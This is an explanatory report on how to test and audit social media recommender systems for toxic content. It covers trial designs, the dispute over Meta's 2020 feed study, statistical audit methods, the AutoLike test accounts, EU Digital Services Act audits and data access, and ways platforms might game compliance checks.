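Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. By that standard, their own experiment was long enough to measure the effect once users had adjusted, but the six-week extension in 2022 and the single month that Kalra analysed were too short. But people drop out of long trials, which can make the groups harder to compare. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, 16,823 people answered the first survey and only 3,739 answered the last.

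The platform boosted the sleep campaign's clips for only a week, whereas a law would keep acting on the feed. The fading of the campaign's effect is therefore not evidence that the effect of a permanent rule would fade. The campaign does suggest that a change can last at least eight weeks after its cause ends, which is a problem for any trial that switches users back and forth between feeds.

### The dispute over the 2020 Meta study

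Guess and colleagues ran an experiment with Meta from 24 September to 23 December 2020 that compared Facebook's ordinary ranked feed with a chronological one. They found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed. Some readers concluded that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. Meta's emergency measures during the 2020 election led to a dispute over the experiment.

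In a letter to *Science* (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*), Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed during the experiment, to limit misinformation around the election. In a separate set of Facebook data, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of these changes. They conclude that the changes may account for a considerable part of the difference that the Meta study found.

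A simple calculation suggests that the measures would not explain the whole difference between the two feeds. If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the ranked feed was 59. If the measures caused the whole 24% fall and were active throughout the experiment, the ranked feed's share would have been 59 ÷ 0.76 = 78 without them, still 22% lower than the chronological feed's. The correction would be smaller if the measures began only after the election, when nearly half of the experiment was over.

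This estimate is rough because the two research groups defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their figure. If the surge hid part of the measures' effect, the correction should be larger. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) repeats the warning that a temporary measure may explain the result.

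Courthouse News reports that *Science* also published an editorial and a letter from the original authors, who had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about the changes. According to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but says it had no right to approve the results before publication.

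The researchers had registered their plans in advance, but a platform that changes its ranking is not required to do so. A regulator who relies on a company's trial could demand a dated log of every important change to the control feed, or require the company to keep that feed fixed. However, keeping it fixed might leave users without an emergency measure during a crisis.

### Trials that come closer to a platform-wide rule

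Several designs capture some of what a small trial misses.

| Design | What it captures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise whole regions | Friends and local creators face the same rule | Much less precision |
| Randomise clusters of connected users | Users who influence one another get the same feed | Less precision, and clusters that overlap |
| Train a separate system for each group | Each feed learns only from its own users | Less data, so worse recommendations |
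| Split the posts as well as the users | Each group has its own pool of posts | Fewer posts for each user to choose from |
| Alternate the rule over time | Everyone is under the same rule at once | Effects that carry over from one period to the next |
| Introduce the rule in stages | Spillovers appear as more users join | Months of delay, and no control group at the end |
| Run the same trial on several platforms | Displacement between those platforms | Legal powers and cooperation between rivals |

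The loss of precision from randomising regions can be severe, because people in the same region resemble one another and live through the same local events. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent users with this formula:

Equivalent users = total users ÷ (1 + (users per region − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) measures how alike people in the same region are, from 0 to 1. With a million users in 100 regions and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial is about as precise as one that randomises 9,900 individuals.

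Randomising by region also works badly when people everywhere watch the same creators. On a platform such as TipTop, where each user sees posts in a chosen language, randomising by language would separate creators much better. But India has few languages with enough users for this, and speakers of different languages may differ in other ways. Another option is to randomise by clusters based on what people watch. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, such clusters reduced the bias from shared data less than separate training or separate pools of posts did, but they didn't make the recommendations worse.

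Separate training creates a bias of its own when the groups differ in size. If 1% of users get the new feed and 99% keep the old one, the new system is trained on far less data, and people may use it less for that reason alone. To avoid this, Brennan and colleagues describe comparing two groups of equal size, each with its own data, and leaving everyone else out of the comparison. The platform still has to train and store extra models, which becomes expensive if it runs many trials at once.

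Turning the rule on and off for everyone avoids the need for two groups, but the time between switches has to be long enough for earlier effects to fade. If effects last eight weeks, as they did after the sleep campaign, switching every week would mix the effects of the two conditions. Longer periods make it harder to separate the rule's effect from the effects of elections, holidays and other events.

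Introducing a rule in stages can show whether a small trial was misleading. In the earlier example of spillovers, toxic posts seen by the control group fell from 100 to 90 as the rule spread from 1% to 50% of users, even though the control group's ranking hadn't changed. Li, Wang and Wang propose a related check for trials with shared data. If a platform gives more users the system that seemed better in the trial and overall performance gets worse, that system is probably the worse one.

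Other things can change between stages of a rollout, so a regulator would learn more by applying the rule to different shares of users in different regions at the same time, such as 1%, 50% and 100%. Comparing control users in the 1% and 50% regions would measure the spillover directly, and comparing the 100% regions with the others would come close to measuring the effect of a platform-wide rule. These estimates would also be less precise, because each comparison uses only some of the regions.

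To measure displacement, a trial has to follow people from one platform to another. Stray and colleagues changed the same person's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X together, so they could measure how people shifted their time among the three on a computer, but not to TikTok or to phones. A regulator with the necessary powers could order several platforms to apply a rule in the same regions on the same dates. Volunteers in each region could supply records of their time on every app, so the companies wouldn't have to match their users' accounts. The volunteers would give up some privacy, and people in the control regions would have to wait months for any protection the rule offered.

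## Checking whether a platform complies

Once a rule is in force, a regulator must check whether a platform follows it. The platform controls the recommender system, changes it often and usually keeps it secret. The regulator can still test the system from outside by giving it chosen inputs and studying the feeds it produces. Computer scientists call this black-box access.

### Comparing feeds that should be alike

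In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2020) designed a test of whether a platform complies with what they call counterfactual regulations. These rules require a platform to show similar feeds to users who differ only in one stated respect. For example, left-wing and right-wing users should see similar articles with medical advice on COVID-19.

Cen and Shah consider two feeds similar enough if nobody could confidently tell, from the decisions people made after seeing them, that the feeds came from different inputs. Auditors can check this by comparing the feeds, without observing any decisions, because people's decisions contain no more information about how the feeds differ than the feeds themselves do.

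The audit has four steps:

1. Choose a pair of users, real or invented, who differ only in the stated respect.
2. Run the platform's system on both and collect a feed of m posts for each.
3. Estimate the features that matter from each feed, such as its toxic share.
4. Fail the platform if the estimates differ by more than a tolerance, which shrinks as m grows.

If the only feature is the toxic share, with a for one feed and b for the other, the platform fails when:

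(a − b)² ÷ (a × (1 − a)) ≥ 2c ÷ m

The auditor sets c by choosing a false-positive rate, the chance of failing a platform that treats both users alike. For a rate of 5%, c is 3.84. With 500 posts in each feed and a equal to 7%, the platform fails if the shares differ by more than about 3.2 percentage points. Cen and Shah cap the false-positive rate so that regulators don't spend money on baseless cases. They set no cap on the opposite error, passing a platform that treats the users differently, which becomes more likely as the feeds get shorter.

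A similarity rule limits the difference between feeds but not how toxic they are. A platform that showed both users 50% toxic posts would pass. It would even be allowed a larger difference, 6.2 points, because shares near one half vary more by chance. Cen and Shah found more generally that more varied feeds pass more easily, and they welcome this because it gives platforms a reason to show diverse content. With toxic posts, the same effect gives platforms a reason to show more of them, so a rule would also need to limit the toxic share itself.

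They also prove that, under certain conditions, a platform can pass the audit without losing revenue. The proof requires that the platform can adjust some feature of the feed to make the test easier to pass without affecting revenue. A test of the toxic share alone offers no such feature, so the proof doesn't show that a platform could comply with a toxicity rule without losing revenue.

### Two accounts and a permitted gap

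Suppose a rule lets a platform raise the share of toxic posts by up to 2 percentage points for people who have watched them before. A regulator creates two accounts with the same age, location and type of phone. Each watches 100 videos. All of account A's are harmless, while half of account B's are toxic.

In the next 500 posts, A gets 35 toxic ones (7%) and B gets 55 (11%). The gap of 4 points is twice what the rule permits, but chance could explain the excess:

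Standard error = √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 500 + 0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 500) = 1.8 points

The excess of 2 points is 1.1 standard errors, less than the 1.645 the regulator needs to keep false positives at 5%. If the shares were the same in 2,000 posts from each account, the standard error would be 0.9 points and the excess would count as a violation.

| Posts from each account | Observed gap that counts as a violation | Chance of catching a platform whose true gap is 4 points |
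|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6 points | 13% |
| 500 | 5.0 points | 30% |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 47% |
| 2,000 | 3.5 points | 72% |
| 5,000 | 2.9 points | 97% |

The regulator would need about 2,500 posts from each account to catch this platform 80% of the time.

Even that is optimistic, because the calculation treats posts as independent draws, but posts in one account's feed resemble one another. The formula for trials that randomise whole regions applies here, with accounts in place of regions. If ρ is 0.01, 2,500 posts from a single account provide only as much information as about 96 independent posts, while 50 posts from each of 50 accounts with the same history provide as much as nearly 1,700. Using many accounts also avoids long sessions, in which scrolling changes an account's history.

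Testing many kinds of user also makes false accusations more likely. If a regulator tests 100 pairs at a false-positive rate of 5%, a platform exactly at the permitted gap will fail about five of them by chance. Cutting the rate to 0.05% per pair keeps the chance of any false accusation below 5%. But with 2,000 posts per account, this raises the gap that counts as a violation from 3.5 to 5.0 points, and the test then detects the platform with a 4-point gap only about 14% of the time on each pair. Cen and Shah suggest instead failing a platform only if it fails more than a set fraction of the pairs.

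In all these versions, a platform passes whenever the regulator has too little data to prove a violation, which gives the platform a reason to make data hard to collect. A law could instead require the platform to prove that its gap is below 2 points. With 5,000 posts per account, it would have to show an observed gap of about 1 point or less. The platform can produce more data far more cheaply than the regulator can, so it makes sense for the platform to fail when the data are inconclusive.

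### Who chooses the baseline?

In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) compare each user's feed with a baseline feed for the same user, rather than with another user's feed. The baseline is meant to contain what the user has agreed to see. By default, it draws posts at random from sources the user has chosen, such as friends and followed accounts. The platform passes if a statistical test can't distinguish the two feeds. No official has to define harmful content, and Cen, Mądry and Shah see this as a way to avoid American free-speech objections.

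The test can leave a platform a lot of freedom. In the paper's simulation, each feed has 30 posts and a single number describes each post. By the paper's formula, two feeds with the same spread pass unless their averages differ by almost 0.8 standard deviations.

The main objection is that choosing a baseline is itself a policy decision. Asha, the imaginary user from the comparison of random and chronological feeds, follows 16 polite accounts and 4 abusive ones that post more often. Two methods that both sound neutral give her very different baselines. Drawing at random from all the accounts' posts produces a baseline that is 60% toxic, like her chronological feed, while picking an account at random and then one of its posts produces one that is 20% toxic. Asha's personalised feed hides the abusive accounts, so under either method it could fail the audit for being too different from the baseline.

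Cen and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that the baseline for a user who enjoys conspiracy theories will include them, so the platform may keep showing them to that user. They therefore recommend combining their audit with other rules. Their framework also relies on the platform to run the baseline system and lets the auditor choose the test users.

A one-sided test would suit a toxicity rule better. It would fail a platform only if a user's feed were more toxic than the baseline, so Asha's feed would pass. Ben's would fail, because he follows only polite accounts but gets abusive recommendations from strangers. The test works less well on platforms such as TipTop, where people follow few accounts, so there is little to build a baseline from.

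### Steering test accounts with AutoLike

The paired test needs accounts with particular histories, and a scripted account may scroll for a long time before it is shown enough videos on a rare theme. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes software that steers an account towards a chosen topic. The software runs TikTok on an Android phone, transcribes each video's audio and combines the transcript with the video's description. A classifier then scores the text from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches the topic and how negative it is.

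In the full design, a program learns by trial and error whether to skip, watch, like, bookmark or repost each video. After each action, it receives a reward based on the next video:

Reward = 1 − (distance from the target ÷ √2)

If the target is a very negative video about eating disorders, with scores of (1, 1), a video with scores of (0.6, 0.8) is 0.45 away and earns a reward of 0.68. Over thousands of videos, the program would learn which actions change the feed fastest.

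Le and colleagues could not run it for that long on TikTok because a thousand videos would take at least eight hours and TikTok's bot detection sometimes stopped the accounts. They therefore tested a simpler version that liked matching videos and skipped the rest, alongside a control account that only scrolled. Once the simpler version had gone through at least 100 videos and liked four of the last ten, it stopped liking and scrolled through 50 more.

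The account steered towards pets received about three times as many matching videos as the control account, and the one steered towards sports received about twice as many. An account that liked sad videos on any subject got no more of them than the control. But one that liked sad videos about mental health had received twice as many of them as the control when it stopped liking them, and three times as many by the end. Apparently, it wasn't enough to stop liking such videos for TikTok to stop recommending them.

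Each of these experiments used one account, so they don't measure how much results vary by chance. The classifier also performed poorly on some of the subjects that matter most to regulators. In a check of 126 videos, it identified those about mental health with 77% precision and 87% recall, but it was inaccurate on videos with self-harm hashtags and often labelled eating-disorder videos as mental health.

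A regulator with a better classifier could use AutoLike to measure how many likes fill a feed with a harmful theme and how many skips clear it. Repeating the test with accounts registered as 15 and 25 years old would show whether the platform protects teenagers. Because the software seeks out harmful videos, it measures what the system gives someone who shows an interest in them rather than what the average user sees. The TikTok case is about users who show such an interest.

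### Audits and data access under EU law

Test accounts only approximate Cen and Shah's audit, in which the platform runs its own system on inputs the auditor chooses. Auditors hired under the Digital Services Act could carry out the full audit. Article 37 requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor at least once a year and give the auditor access to the relevant data.

In the first round, published in late 2024, auditors gave every company except Wikipedia a negative overall verdict, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. Failing to comply with even one duty was enough for a negative verdict. The audit firm KPMG (2026) reports that positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%.

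Those percentages are weak evidence of what users see. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) explains that when auditors reviewed the duties to assess and reduce risks, they mostly checked paperwork, such as whether a platform had documented its process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. Only X received any negative opinions on these duties. Auditors declined to give an opinion on four companies that the Commission was already investigating, so the audits provided less information about the companies whose compliance was most in doubt.

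Solarova and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to audit methods developed for financial reports and IT controls, which change slowly. An auditor can confirm once a year that a platform has a down-ranking setting, but the setting's effect may change whenever the system retrains. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that auditors also took different approaches to the same duties on recommender systems, which makes their verdicts hard to compare. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied the audit reports on 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices.

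The 2026 reports are now appearing. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that these reports measure companies against the risks listed in the Act and don't address whether users are safe. Auditors sometimes reject a client's arguments. FTI Consulting, for example, rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row after the company again refused to check ages across its site.

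Article 40 lets outside researchers do some of the checking. Those who meet its conditions can ask for a platform's publicly accessible data, such as posts and their view counts. Vetted researchers can also apply through a national regulator for internal data to study systemic risks. The Commission adopted the detailed rules for vetted access only in 2025. Regulators can also demand data themselves, and Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that they can require platforms to explain their algorithms.

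This access matters more because older sources have closed. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta shut CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Article 40 has been slow to replace them so far. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. On 16 July 2026 it accepted X's plan for fixing this and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Researchers may therefore have to wait until January 2027 for access that the law already required.

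The Act also never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering only aggregated datasets they have defined in advance. Monthly totals would be nearly useless for checking compliance with a toxicity rule. Researchers would need the number of toxic posts shown to each user in a random sample, and the text of those posts to check the labels.

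### How a platform can pass without complying

**Tuning to the classifier.** A platform that knows which classifier the regulator uses can hide exactly the posts that classifier flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, 70 were toxic, and the classifier flagged 56 of them along with 46 harmless ones. If the platform hides all 102, the classifier will flag none of the remaining 898, but 14 of them (1.6%) are still toxic. If users then learn to rephrase their insults so that the classifier catches only 40% of toxic posts, the toxic share of visible posts rises to 4.5%, and the classifier still flags none of them.

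To check whether a platform has tuned its feed to the classifier, a regulator can have people label a fresh random sample of the posts users saw, and compare their count of harmful posts with the classifier's. It can also look at scores just below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.3 and posts scoring between 0.25 and 0.3 suddenly become much more common in feeds, the platform may be favouring posts that barely pass, or users may be writing more of them. Keeping the classifier secret would make tuning harder, but it isn't fair to expect companies to obey a secret standard. A regulator could publish its definition of harmful content and some labelled examples, and keep only its test posts secret.

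**Treating test accounts differently.** Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test. A recommender system could similarly show less toxic content to test accounts, since TikTok already detects some automated accounts. A regulator can check for this by asking volunteers to share their viewing records and feeds, then having test accounts replay the same viewing. This applies Cen and Shah's paired test to accounts that differ only in whether a person or a script controls them. If the volunteers' feeds are clearly more toxic, the test accounts' feeds do not represent what real people see. The regulator can also demand the platform's logs to see whether it applied different settings to suspected bots.

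A platform might also comply only while someone is testing it. Huleihel and Refael (2024) raise this objection to one-off audits in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* and propose monitoring feeds over time instead. Repeated unannounced checks can detect much of this behavior. Suppose a platform breaks the rule on one day in ten, and a check on such a day always detects the violation. Four checks on random days will miss it 66% of the time, but after a year of four checks a month, the chance of missing it every time is below 1%.

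**Reporting averages.** Suppose a platform has 1,000 users and reduces toxic posts only for those who saw few of them.

| | Toxic posts a month, before | Toxic posts a month, after |
|---|---|---|
| 900 light viewers, each | 10 | 2 |
| 100 heavy viewers, each | 100 | 100 |
| Average of all users | 19 | 11.8 |

The platform can truthfully report a 38% fall even though nothing has changed for the people who see the most harmful content. Measuring toxic posts as a share of the feed can also mislead. If a user sees 20 toxic posts among 200 and the platform adds 200 harmless ones, the toxic share halves, but she still sees 20 toxic posts.

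A regulator should ask for the number of toxic posts as well as their share, and for the exposure of the most exposed 10% and 1% of users. Cen and Shah test each pair of users separately because a good average can hide bad results for a minority. Huleihel and Refael prefer to average over users. They argue that a test based on the most easily influenced user would raise too many false alarms, and that anyone could distort it by creating fake accounts that behave even more extremely. Measuring the most exposed 1% of a large random sample is a reasonable compromise. A handful of fake accounts would barely affect the result, and a platform could not meet the limit by improving only the feeds of people who already saw little abuse.
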